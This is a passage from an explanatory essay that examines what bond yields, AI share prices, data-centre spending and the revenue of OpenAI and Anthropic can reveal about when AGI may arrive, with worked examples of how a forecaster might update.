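At some maturities, the simple average fall was more than ten basis points (0.1 percentage points), and yields were still lower six weeks after the release. The permutation test on the shorter-window regression gave p-values of 1% or less for Treasury bonds of five to thirty years, 4% for two-year bonds and 16% for one-year bonds. The p-values for TIPS of five years or more were 1–2%. The time-shift test gave weaker results, with p-values of 3–9% for the same Treasury bonds and 7% for the same TIPS.

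Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by what happened to the Metaculus forecast for general AI between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after. The median date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. The p-values below are corrected for the number of bonds tested:

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
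| All 30 | 3.9% | 13.2% | 8.0% | 15.0% |
| 17 with an earlier AGI date | 0.7% | 4.0% | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| 13 with a later AGI date | 97.6% | 74.4% | 100% | 100% |

In the shorter window, the fall in bond yields around the 17 AI model releases is hard to explain by chance. The evidence that the fall lasted six weeks is much weaker.

A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for the other don't prove that the groups differ. Andrews and Farboodi ran a more direct test, ranking all 30 releases by the change in the AGI date and by the change in yields. In the shorter window, yields fell more when the AGI date moved earlier. The rank correlation for ten-year TIPS was 0.61, where 1 would mean identical rankings. In the longer window it was only 0.22, which chance could easily produce.

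### What the fall would mean for expected growth

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model, in which one representative person owns everything, to work out what investors might have concluded. The real rates that TIPS prices imply for loans starting ten years from now fell by 0.098 percentage points around an average release, relative to an average date. By the interest-rate formula, investors may have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 percentage points. They may instead have lowered their forecast of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, if γ is 2, because the formula multiplies expected growth by γ. The fall could also reflect a mixture of the two.

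Greater uncertainty about growth would also lower rates, but it would lower long-term rates more, because the effects of faster or slower growth compound. Rates fell by about the same amount at every maturity, so Andrews and Farboodi concluded that uncertainty played little role. They also concluded that a change in the chance of an extreme outcome could not be the whole explanation. That change alone would have raised the value of ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS of the same maturity in the same proportion, since both would be worthless after such an outcome. Instead, long-dated ordinary bonds gained more than TIPS of the same maturity, perhaps because investors expected less inflation.

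The model's figures are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected annual growth would have fallen by 1.47 percentage points, for example from 2% to about 0.5%. Alternatively, the yearly chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points. That chance must then have started at 2.93% or higher, which amounts to at least a 59% chance over thirty years, and few investors can have believed that in 2022. Investors might have raised their expectations again between releases, but nothing in the model explains why they would.

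Andrews and Farboodi call the figures surprisingly large and the model's assumptions implausible. They do not choose between this explanation and others in which good news about AI lowers yields, for example because faster growth would improve the government's finances. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron estimate that 0.1 points of extra productivity growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if investors fully took it into account. They find that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 releases. By their estimate, about 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to produce that fall. Similar falls could therefore mean that investors expect either slightly more growth or noticeably less.

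Andrews and Farboodi found some evidence against this fiscal explanation. The price of insurance against a US government default showed no clear response to the releases. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields also did not widen around the 17 releases that brought the expected AGI date closer, as it should have if the government alone had become a safer borrower. But AI news might also have made companies safer borrowers, which would hide the government's effect on the gap.

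### What changed from the 2025 version

In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 releases from 2023 and 2024, including some from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and took the median change in yields instead of running a regression. Their model implied a fall of 0.208 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, about twice the later figure. The later calculation also uses different bonds and looks further into the future, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that investors now react half as much.

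Andrews and Farboodi's 2025 abstract highlighted lower expected growth and a lower chance of extreme outcomes. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) accordingly answered its title question "No". In 2026, Andrews and Farboodi instead emphasise that investors may be taking transformative AI seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets not directly connected to AI. But yields could respond by 0.1 points even if investors only expected AI to eliminate some jobs or hold down inflation.

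The two versions also give different dates for some models. Andrews and Farboodi moved Grok 1.5 from March to May 2024, replaced the December 2024 release of OpenAI's o1 with its September preview, and moved Gemini 2.0 from December to late January. Each change is more than six weeks, so the old and new 15-day windows don't overlap. Yields still fall when the new dates are used, but choosing a release date takes some judgement.

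### Open-weight models

Most of the models in these samples are closed, meaning that only the developer has the underlying files, whereas anyone can download, modify and run an open-weight model. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise with 24 closed and 23 open-weight releases, adding models from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral.

Over a window of 15 trading days on each side, thirty-year Treasury yields fell by 13–18 basis points around releases of closed models and rose by 11–15 around releases of open ones. Pooled across all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero. The difference between open and closed releases had a p-value below 1%, but the rise around open releases alone was less certain, with a p-value of 4–8%. Yields on thirty-year inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) moved less, falling by 7–10 basis points around closed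 releases and rising by 7–9 around open ones, so part of the response in ordinary bonds came from expected inflation.

Björkegren also tried splitting the releases by how well the model performed, how close it was to the best available model, whether the Metaculus AGI date moved earlier or later, and whether an open model was Chinese. None of these splits made a consistent difference. Even if he had chosen the open-closed split because it gave the best result, five independent attempts would produce at least one p-value below 1% by chance only about 5% of the time, so the open-closed result is probably not due to chance alone.

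Yields moved in opposite directions around open and closed model releases, even though the models use similar technology and the forecast AGI date moved similarly around both. This makes it harder to treat yields as a measure of AI progress. Björkegren suggests that open models might encourage more kinds of companies to borrow and invest, or that investors expect the gains to go to different people. In either case, yields would depend on how AI spreads as well as how soon AGI arrives.

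His result also conflicts with the importance Andrews and Farboodi give to the Metaculus date. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own list, yields still fell around the releases with an earlier AGI date, but the evidence was weaker. The two studies cover much the same three years, and data from more releases are needed to tell which way of dividing the releases matters.

### Whether the releases caused the falls

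Much of the movement came before the models were released. In Björkegren's data on closed releases, the ten-year yield had fallen 12.5 basis points by the day before release and 19.5 by the end of the window. Leaks could explain some of this, but yields often started falling two or three weeks before a release, while bettors on the prediction market Polymarket became more confident about GPT-5's release date only about four days beforehand. Bond traders might have heard how good a model was without knowing its release date, or other events might have moved yields.

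PIMCO looked only at release days, which leaves less room for other events to affect the result. It tracked the real interest rate that bond prices imply for the five-year period starting five years later. On 43 release days since January 2023, this rate fell by a total of about one percentage point, though it rose by about one point over the whole period. If the rate typically moves by six basis points a day, a total change that large over 43 days would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. This makes it more likely that the releases had an effect, but it isn't independent confirmation, because it covers many of the same releases. PIMCO also attributes about half of the fall in long-term yields to a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, which can shrink without any change in expected growth.

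The longer windows included other news. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. The windows for two releases in late January 2025 include the day Nvidia's shares plunged after DeepSeek released R1. Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates in turn, and yields still fell around the releases with an earlier AGI date, though the result sometimes stopped being significant. The result for long-term bonds remained significant when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or Treasury auctions, and when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

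Other market data provide weaker evidence that the releases were big news. Treasury trading volumes were not unusual around them, and neither Nvidia's share price nor the S&P 500 showed a consistent response. In the 2025 version, yields fell more consistently than usual around releases, but their moves were no larger than usual. Andrews and Farboodi had expected large moves in no consistent direction, since important news could easily be good one time and bad the next.

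The definition of good news is also weak. It depends on the median answer to one Metaculus question, and a tiny shift counts as much as a large one. The median may also respond to other events in the same six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi compared this measure with another question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. The probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the 13 releases classed as bad news, compared with 1.3 around the 17 classed as good. The bad news was on average only less good, which may explain why yields did not rise around those releases.

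### What the falls can say about AGI timelines

An event study measures how investors' beliefs changed, but not what they believed at the start. The same change in yields could come from investors who moved their expected date for AGI from 2060 to 2055 or from 2035 to 2034. Comparing how different maturities respond might reveal more about timing. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Farboodi inferred from the small response of short-term yields that investors expected the effects in a few years. In the larger 2026 sample, however, TIPS yields fell most at short maturities around the 17 releases with an earlier AGI date. Most forecasts put AGI more than two years away, so the yield on a two-year bond probably fell because of expectations about the near future, such as Federal Reserve policy.

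A bigger problem is the dispute over whether good AI news raises or lowers yields. A forecaster might give AGI within five years a 30% chance. If expected growth drives yields, the forecaster might give falling yields around releases a 20% chance if AGI is near and a 40% chance if it is not. If good AI news lowers yields, these chances might be reversed. A forecaster who finds both theories equally plausible should expect falling yields 30% of the time whether or not AGI is near, and so should not change the AGI forecast when yields fall. Someone who is 70% confident in the growth theory should lower it to about 25%.

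Even that change may be too large, because investors are reacting to models that forecasters can test themselves. Surveying bond investors before and after a major release might help more than adding another 30 dates, since it could show directly whether their growth expectations had risen or fallen.

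## Share prices, company valuations and spending on data centres

Investors who expect AGI soon may prefer buying shares in AI companies and chipmakers to betting against bonds. Those shares have risen sharply since late 2022, and the largest technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres. People often cite both facts as signs that investors and managers expect something like AGI. But share prices also depend on who will profit from AI, and companies have reasons to build data centres even if AGI is far away.

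### What goes into a share price

In the simplest case, a company pays the same amount D per share every year, investors want a yearly return of r, and the share price is D ÷ r. If D is $10 and r is 5%, the share costs $200. If AI doubled D, the price would rise to $400 if r stayed the same, but would remain $200 if r also doubled.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates, but they gave four reasons not to infer AI timelines from share prices. The most important was that shares would be worth nothing if AI killed everyone. Shareholders might also get little of the money if AI goes well, since a government might nationalise the company that built it, and OpenAI had promised to cap its investors' profits. Higher interest rates also reduce the present value of future profits, so the prospect of transformative AI could lower share prices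 even as it raised expected profits. Finally, some of the leading AI companies are private, so even if investors were sure that OpenAI would build transformative AI within a year, its value would not appear in any share index.

A commenter accepted most of this but thought chipmakers' shares were still informative. Most chipmakers are public companies that private rivals would struggle to displace, and they profit from AI whoever builds it. Comparing their shares with the rest of the market also removes some of the effect of interest rates, which influence all share prices. The commenter pointed out that Nvidia's shares had risen by about 161% in less than a year. Chow and colleagues had suggested that betting on higher interest rates might return 162% over the long term. Nvidia was clearly the better trade, but its rise is weak evidence about AGI, because chip sales would also rise sharply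 if businesses just wanted more chatbots.

Another exchange in the comments shows that an inference from share prices can depend heavily on one assumption. Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, reportedly in return for up to $105 billion of revenue. One commenter multiplied this revenue by ten, because Microsoft's shares were trading at about ten times its revenue, and concluded that the deal could add $1 trillion, or 60%, to Microsoft's value. Another replied that the multiple applies to annual revenue. If the $105 billion arrived over ten years, the same method would give an increase of only about 6%. Microsoft's shares rose by about 1% after the announcement, a normal daily movement, though investors had probably expected the deal.

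Share prices can fall while demand for AI is rising. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their results in late October 2026. Amazon's shares fell by 7% although its cloud revenue had grown by 39%. Alphabet's fell by 13%, partly because growth in its search business had slowed and its AI answers still earned less from advertising than ordinary search links. Investors were worried about costs and who would profit, so the fall gives little reason to expect AGI to arrive later.

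### Probability and payoff

Even if investors price an AI company correctly, the price reveals only the chance of success multiplied by the payoff. Suppose that a company is worth $1.4 trillion today and will eventually be worth either a large amount or nothing. Leaving aside the discount for waiting:

7% × $20 trillion = 70% × $2 trillion = $1.4 trillion

Investors who give a company a 7% chance of being worth $20 trillion would pay the same price for it as investors who give it a 70% chance of being worth $2 trillion. The first group may be thinking of AGI, while the second may expect only a very successful software company.

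The price does set an upper limit on the chance investors give to a very high valuation. If the company's shares can't be worth less than nothing, investors who value it at $1.4 trillion can't on average give it more than a 7% chance of being worth $20 trillion. A forecaster who gives that outcome a 30% chance should value the company at $6 trillion or more, and so disagrees with the market. But the disagreement may be about how much of the gain shareholders will keep rather than about AI.

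A company's share price is even less informative about when investors expect AGI because they discount later payoffs. If they want a return of 10% a year, a 9% chance that the company will be worth $20 trillion in three years is worth about $1.4 trillion today, and so is a 29% chance that it will be worth $20 trillion in fifteen years.

### AI shares as insurance

Share prices may also be high because investors are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who worry that an AI breakthrough will enrich the private owners of AI companies at everyone else's expense. They can't invest in the private companies, so they buy listed AI shares, which would pay the most if the breakthrough came and they needed the money.

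In the main example, a breakthrough raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends on AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, compared with 1.2 times for other shares. An extra dollar becomes worth about 3.2 times as much to the household, because the household is poorer and, in the model, strongly dislikes risk.

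If such a breakthrough has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. With no chance of a breakthrough, both would cost about 9.5 times. A 1% yearly chance adds up to about 5% over five years, so AI shares could cost twice as much as others relative to their dividends even if investors thought an early breakthrough very unlikely.

A 20% chance that the breakthrough causes extinction would lower the ratio from 2 to 1.7, because the insurance has no value if nobody survives to use it. A credible government promise to redistribute the gains would also lower the price of AI shares, even if it didn't change when AGI arrives.

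AI agents wrote most of the paper, and Chen warns in the preface that one proposition is wrong as written. That proposition concerns whether households would block AI development, so the share prices don't depend on it. But the evidence from real markets is thin. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but it includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and part of the difference comes from faster profit growth.

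### How a boom and crash can be rational

Uncertainty about growth can raise share prices even when expected growth stays the same. If a company's dividends grow at a rate g forever and investors require a return of r, its share price is the next dividend divided by r − g. With r at 8% and g at 4%, the price is 25 times the dividend. Suppose instead that investors think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. The share would be worth 14 times the dividend at 1% growth and 100 times at 7%, so they would pay about 57 times. Expected growth is still 4%, but the price has more than doubled. If growth then turns out to be 1%, the price falls by 75%, even though investors valued the share rationally.

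The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi applied this idea to internet shares in a 2006 paper. According to the asset manager PWL Capital, they found that the shares' volatility implied about as much uncertainty as was needed to justify their late-1990s prices.

In *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009), Pástor and Veronesi gave another reason why a crash can be rational. While a new technology is small, its failure would barely affect investors' total wealth, so they demand little extra return for the risk. Once the whole economy seems likely to adopt it, its productivity will affect nearly everything they own. They then demand a higher return, which lowers share prices. Good news about the technology raises share prices at first by raising expected profits, but can later lower them by making adoption more likely. Investors in the model never expect the crash. It shows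 up in hindsight because researchers study technologies the economy went on to adopt.

Pástor and Veronesi found similar patterns in American railway shares, which fell further than other shares before and during 1857, and in internet shares. The NASDAQ's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market as a whole, doubled between 1997 and 2002. If they are right, a crash in AI shares could mean that AI is about to spread through the economy.

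*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) disputes this. Gutierrez and Ready reran the model and found that, with its standard settings, prices crash only if the economy must decide on a single preset date whether to adopt the technology. Shortly before that date, a little good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", and the risk jumps. If the economy can adopt at any time, the risk builds gradually and prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi missed this because they reported only the price-to-book ratio for that version, and the ratio can fall while the price rises.

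The data also fit the theory poorly. Internet companies' profitability fell along with their share prices, but under the theory it should be rising when the crash comes. AI companies' profitability and share prices rose together from October 2022 to December 2025. A crash in AI shares would therefore be more likely to mean that profits had fallen short of expectations than that adoption was close. These data don't affect the 2006 argument about uncertainty, so high prices could still be rational without implying that investors expect AGI.

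### Spending compared with past booms

Spending on data centres is harder to dismiss than share prices, because companies lose real money if they are wrong. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected the capital expenditure (capex) of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
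| Capex, $ billion | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
| Relative to US GDP | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

The percentages are approximate, since the companies also spend abroad and on things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Spending has since run ahead of the 2026 forecast. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, reports that the four companies other than Oracle spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their planned spending for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion by October. Adding Wachter and Wachter's figure for Oracle gives about $785–805 billion, or 2.5% of GDP. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity, so a small fall in capex doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become less confident. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators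 to spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

AI spending is already well above the peak of telecommunications spending in the boom of the late 1990s, which was about 1.5% of GDP. Telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed. They were right that the internet would matter, but many expected the demand too early.

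Wachter and Wachter consider railways the closest parallel. The United States had about 9,000 miles of track in 1850, 164,000 in 1890 and 254,000 at the peak in 1916. Income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910, or only about 1.7% a year. Railways transformed the country, but the rapid building of track was not a sign of explosive growth.

AI investors need returns sooner than railway investors did. Railway track lasts for decades, but Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts about four years. Companies that buy chips in 2026 therefore need them to pay off by about 2030. This makes AI spending better evidence about the next few years than railway building was, although the returns could come from ordinary AI products rather than AGI.

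### From spending to productivity

Wachter and Wachter infer what managers believe from what they spend, an approach that economists call revealed preference. They assume that companies invest only if they expect at least to break even. In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

The most profitable amount of capital is then proportional to z. If companies want twice as much capital, they must believe that AI has become twice as productive.

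Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The companies therefore started with 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion of capital. Between 2024 and 2027 they are expected to spend a total of $2,452 billion. In the model, they first replace the worn-out quarter and expand the stock by a factor m, and then spend three years replacing a quarter of the larger stock:

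2,452 = 620 × [0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m]

This gives m ≈ 2.7, so the spending makes sense if AI has become 2.7 times as productive. The AI sector was about 3% of the economy before the boom, and making it 2.7 times as large adds about 5% to GDP.

Wachter and Wachter then allow for another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each with a 50% chance:

| Scenario | Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI share of output |
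|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The scenarios have more dramatic names than their figures warrant. Even in the singularity scenario, AI adds only about 7% a year on average between 2024 and 2030, far less than the usual definition of transformative AI requires.

### The assumptions behind the result

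Only the 5% comes from the investment figures. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because 50% represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Nothing in the data shows that a further boom would be as large as the first. They support the choice partly with forecasts from Metaculus, so a forecaster who relies on Metaculus would count some of the same evidence twice. They also give Metaculus' median date for AGI as about 2028, but that was roughly its median for weakly general AI, not for general AI.

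The higher scenarios also depend heavily on how much of the 2022 spending was for AI. If half of it went on things like warehouses, and that half stayed constant afterwards, AI capital would have started at $310 billion and grown 4.4-fold. The first boom would still add about 5% to GDP, because a sector half the size would have grown by a larger factor. But after two further booms of 4.4-fold each, the extra GDP would be nearly 130% instead of 58%.

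The 2.7-fold jump itself is more robust. Nearly half of the $2,452 billion is the estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance. If the companies spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, the jump would be 2.4-fold. It would be 2.2-fold if the yearly return investors require from AI projects had fallen from 15% to 10%, since cheaper funding would also lead companies to buy more chips. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

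One estimate of the chance of further booms after 2030 uses share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividends were 1.06% of its price. If investors require a real return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A boom raises AI productivity by 169%, so a 4% yearly chance of one gives average growth of about 7%. This attributes all the expected dividend growth to AI. If two percentage points of it would have happened anyway, the chance falls to 3%. Counting share buybacks, which the dividend figure leaves out, would lower the estimate further.

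### Whether spending reveals what companies believe

Companies may be building for a boom they think is only possible. In Wachter and Wachter's model, a 50% chance of another boom next year raises the most profitable amount of capital by 78% before any boom happens, because extra capacity would be so valuable in a boom that it is worth risking some waste. Wachter and Wachter assume that companies ignored this possibility until 2028. If companies were already allowing for a 50% chance, a jump of about 1.9-fold would be enough to explain their spending.

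Rivalry can also lead companies to spend more than AI is worth. If the winner of a race will earn $1 trillion and the others nothing, five companies that each put their own chances at 40% would each be willing to spend $400 billion. Together they would spend $2 trillion to win $1 trillion, because their estimates add up to 200% and their true chances can't exceed 100%.

Wachter and Wachter respond by repeating the calculation for each company. The implied jump ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle, so every company is behaving as if its own investments had become much more productive. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expected to take its rivals' customers would behave in the same way. The calculation could also understate the jump because, as Wachter and Wachter point out, companies that want to protect a monopoly may invest less than the technology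 would justify.

Vendor financing, in which suppliers help customers to pay, weakens the inference further. Suppose that $100 billion of chips will earn $150 billion if demand is strong and nothing if it isn't. A company that pays in cash needs at least a 67% chance of strong demand to break even. If the chipmaker lends it $80 billion and can't recover the money if the project fails, the company risks $20 billion of its own money and receives $70 billion after repaying the loan if demand is strong. Ignoring interest, it then needs only a 29% chance to break even. The chipmaker might accept this because the chips cost it much less than $100 billion to make.

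Suppliers are helping to finance more of their customers' spending. At CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, equipment purchases financed by suppliers, chiefly Nvidia, grew 12.5-fold in 2025. Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with support from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, according to Finance.ua. But supplier loans probably explain little of the spending up to 2025. In the third quarter of that year, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion left after paying for their capital spending. A year later they were about $45 billion short. Spending in 2027 will therefore depend more on lenders and suppliers, and will be weaker evidence of what the companies believe.

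The companies' plans also depend on a few shared customers. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on large commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. If those two companies are overestimating their future sales, several data-centre builders could be making the same mistake.

### How much the spending should change a forecast

If AGI will need enormous numbers of chips, early AGI more or less requires high capital spending on data centres. A forecaster who gives AGI within five years a 30% chance might think that, if AGI is that near, there is a 90% chance of such spending exceeding 2% of GDP. If AGI is further away, the chance might still be 45%, because ordinary AI products, rivalry or a bubble could produce the same spending. Spending above 2% then has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the forecast from 30% to 46%. If spending had stayed near its 2022 level, the forecast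 should have fallen to about 7%, so low spending would have been much stronger evidence against early AGI than high spending is for it. Nvidia's share price adds little further evidence, since chip orders from the companies building data centres produce much of its profit.

Spending on data centres can also bring AGI closer, even in a bubble, because the chips train models just as well whatever the reason for buying them. If investors stopped funding new data centres, computing power would grow more slowly and might eventually shrink as old chips wore out. A crash would therefore be a reason to expect AGI later, even if higher interest rates had caused the crash and nobody had learned anything new about AI.

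## The revenue of AI companies

Revenue measures existing demand for AI, whereas companies build data centres for demand they expect. A developer can train a model to do well on a benchmark without making it much more useful, but customers can stop paying if it does their work badly. Revenue is therefore harder to inflate than a benchmark score, and some forecasters extrapolate it to estimate when AI will reach a given level of ability. Others point out that AI companies earn very little compared with the world's workers, and infer that AI still lacks important abilities. Both arguments rely mostly on figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, which together seem to have most of the market for the most advanced models.

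### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period. Run rate is recent revenue, usually a month's, scaled up to a year. When a company is growing quickly, its run rate can be much higher than its booked revenue for the year. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, but it booked $4.59 billion that year, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

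Anthropic's figures became more reliable in late October 2026, when it published the prospectus for its initial public offering. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, compared with $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to an amended version of the prospectus (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). First-quarter revenue was $4.73 billion, according to preliminary documents for investors (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*).

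OpenAI is still private, so outsiders depend more on leaks for its revenue figures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* cites an unnamed person for the third-quarter figure, which was nearly three times that of a year earlier.

The run rates come from company statements and press reports. Most of the figures up to August appear in *An update on AI’s most important number*, which You and Bye (2026) wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Anthropic's figures for September and October appear in Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO*, and OpenAI's for September and November in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*.

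| Date | Anthropic's run rate | OpenAI's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1 billion (reported) | About $5.5 billion (reported) |
| August 2025 | – | $13 billion (reported) |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion (reported) | About $21 billion (reported) |
| May 2026 | $47 billion (reported) | – |
| End of July to mid-August 2026 | $65 billion (unnamed source) | Over $40 billion (reported) |
| End of September 2026 | About $71 billion (company) | Close to $50 billion (finance chief) |
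| End of October 2026 | About $81 billion (company) | – |
| End of November 2026 | – | $50 billion (unnamed sources) |

Booked revenue gives a rough check on these figures. Four times a quarter's revenue should be close to the run rate in the middle of that quarter. For Anthropic, this gives $46 billion for mid-May and $68 billion for mid-August, which fit the table well. For OpenAI, it gives $40 billion for mid-August, so the press reports seem to have been about right.

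Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures are hard to compare because the companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. In September, several outlets reported OpenAI's annualized revenue as $70 billion, but that figure was an attempt to show investors what its revenue would be under Anthropic's method. The correct figure under OpenAI's usual method was $50 billion, as Mills (2026) explains in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Anthropic's lead in October was therefore much smaller than the difference between its $81 billion and OpenAI's $50 billion.

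### Growth compared with earlier companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are growing about as fast as any company of their size ever has, or faster, according to You and Bye. Technology companies with more than $1 billion of revenue very rarely grow by more than 100% a year. OpenAI's revenue run rate tripled in the year to August 2026, and Anthropic's grew ninefold in 2025.

You and Bye also add the two companies' run rates together, because Anthropic was taking customers from OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate grew 65-fold between the start of 2025 and July 2026, but the combined run rate grew only about 16-fold. The remaining factor of four came from Anthropic's share of the total rising from 15% to 62%. The combined run rate was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later and $30 billion at the start of 2026. It then rose to $105 billion by August 2026, a pace of 7.5-fold a year.

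This acceleration surprised You and Bye, who would have expected growth to slow as the companies got bigger. One explanation they consider is that AI coding agents became good enough for widespread use in late 2025, around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's revenue had jumped in a similar way after the launch of ChatGPT, growing more than tenfold in 2023, to $1 billion a year, and then only threefold in 2024. If this explanation is right, growth will slow again unless AI crosses another threshold, perhaps by becoming able to complete large projects or do most office work. The other possibility is that every improvement in AI opens new markets, so growth stays fast as long as AI keeps improving.

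If combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. In You and Bye's view, this isn't a reasonable forecast, but it means that within six years either revenue growth will slow or AI will have reshaped the economy.

Growth has slowed since August. Anthropic's run rate at the end of October and OpenAI's $50 billion add up to about $131 billion, which implies that their combined run rate has grown at an annual rate of about 2.4-fold since the start of August. Anthropic's booked revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, after growing about 144% in the second. OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November, and ended November nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook for the quarter. The people who told reporters this blamed much of the shortfall on a weak reception for OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

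These changes cover only a few months, and monthly figures are erratic. Anthropic's run rate rose by roughly $6 billion in August and September combined, then by $10 billion in October. At October's pace, it would grow nearly fivefold in a year. Even 2.4-fold growth would be exceptional for companies this large, although it no longer looks like an acceleration.

A forecaster can decide in advance how a future revenue figure should change their forecast. You and Bye say that a combined run rate of $300 billion in August 2027 would be enough to make AI a trillion-dollar industry eventually, even if its capabilities then stopped improving. To reach that by the end of August, revenue would have to grow 2.7-fold a year from October. At the recent pace, it would reach about $275 billion. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI within five years a 30% chance, and thinks the companies have a 75% chance of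 reaching $300 billion if AGI is that near and a 45% chance if it isn't. The forecast should rise to 42% if they reach it and fall to 16% if they don't. The 45% is fairly high because ordinary improvements to coding agents might be enough to bring revenue to $300 billion.

### From revenue to a date for the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project added revenue to its forecasting model in August 2026, as one way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. It starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The group found that annualised revenue at the leading AI developer had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. If R₀ is revenue today and E₀ is today's score, revenue at a later score E is then

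R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀) ÷ 15)

The forecasters then guess how much revenue the leading developer will have when it first builds an Automated Coder. The equation gives the score at which revenue reaches that amount, and the rest of the model gives the date for that score. The forecasters tie revenue to the score instead of to time so that the forecast changes if companies build data centres more slowly or AI speeds up research.

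For example, a forecaster might expect the leading company to have a run rate of $1 trillion at that point. Revenue would need to grow 15.4-fold from Anthropic's $65 billion at the end of July, which corresponds to a rise of just under 18 points on the index. In August the group put the index at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. At that rate, it would reach 179 in about 1.2 years, around October 2027.

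The forecasters did not expect revenue to grow that quickly. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but they expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five- to sevenfold for the current rate. They noted that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers. A company that raises the share of its chips serving customers from 20% to 60% can sell three times as much without improving its models, but it can't triple that share again. Even if margins and that share stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the index.

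The table gives the number of years it would take a run rate of $65 billion to reach three possible levels:

| Growth per year | $300 billion | $1 trillion | $3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 5-fold | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7-fold | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 10-fold | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

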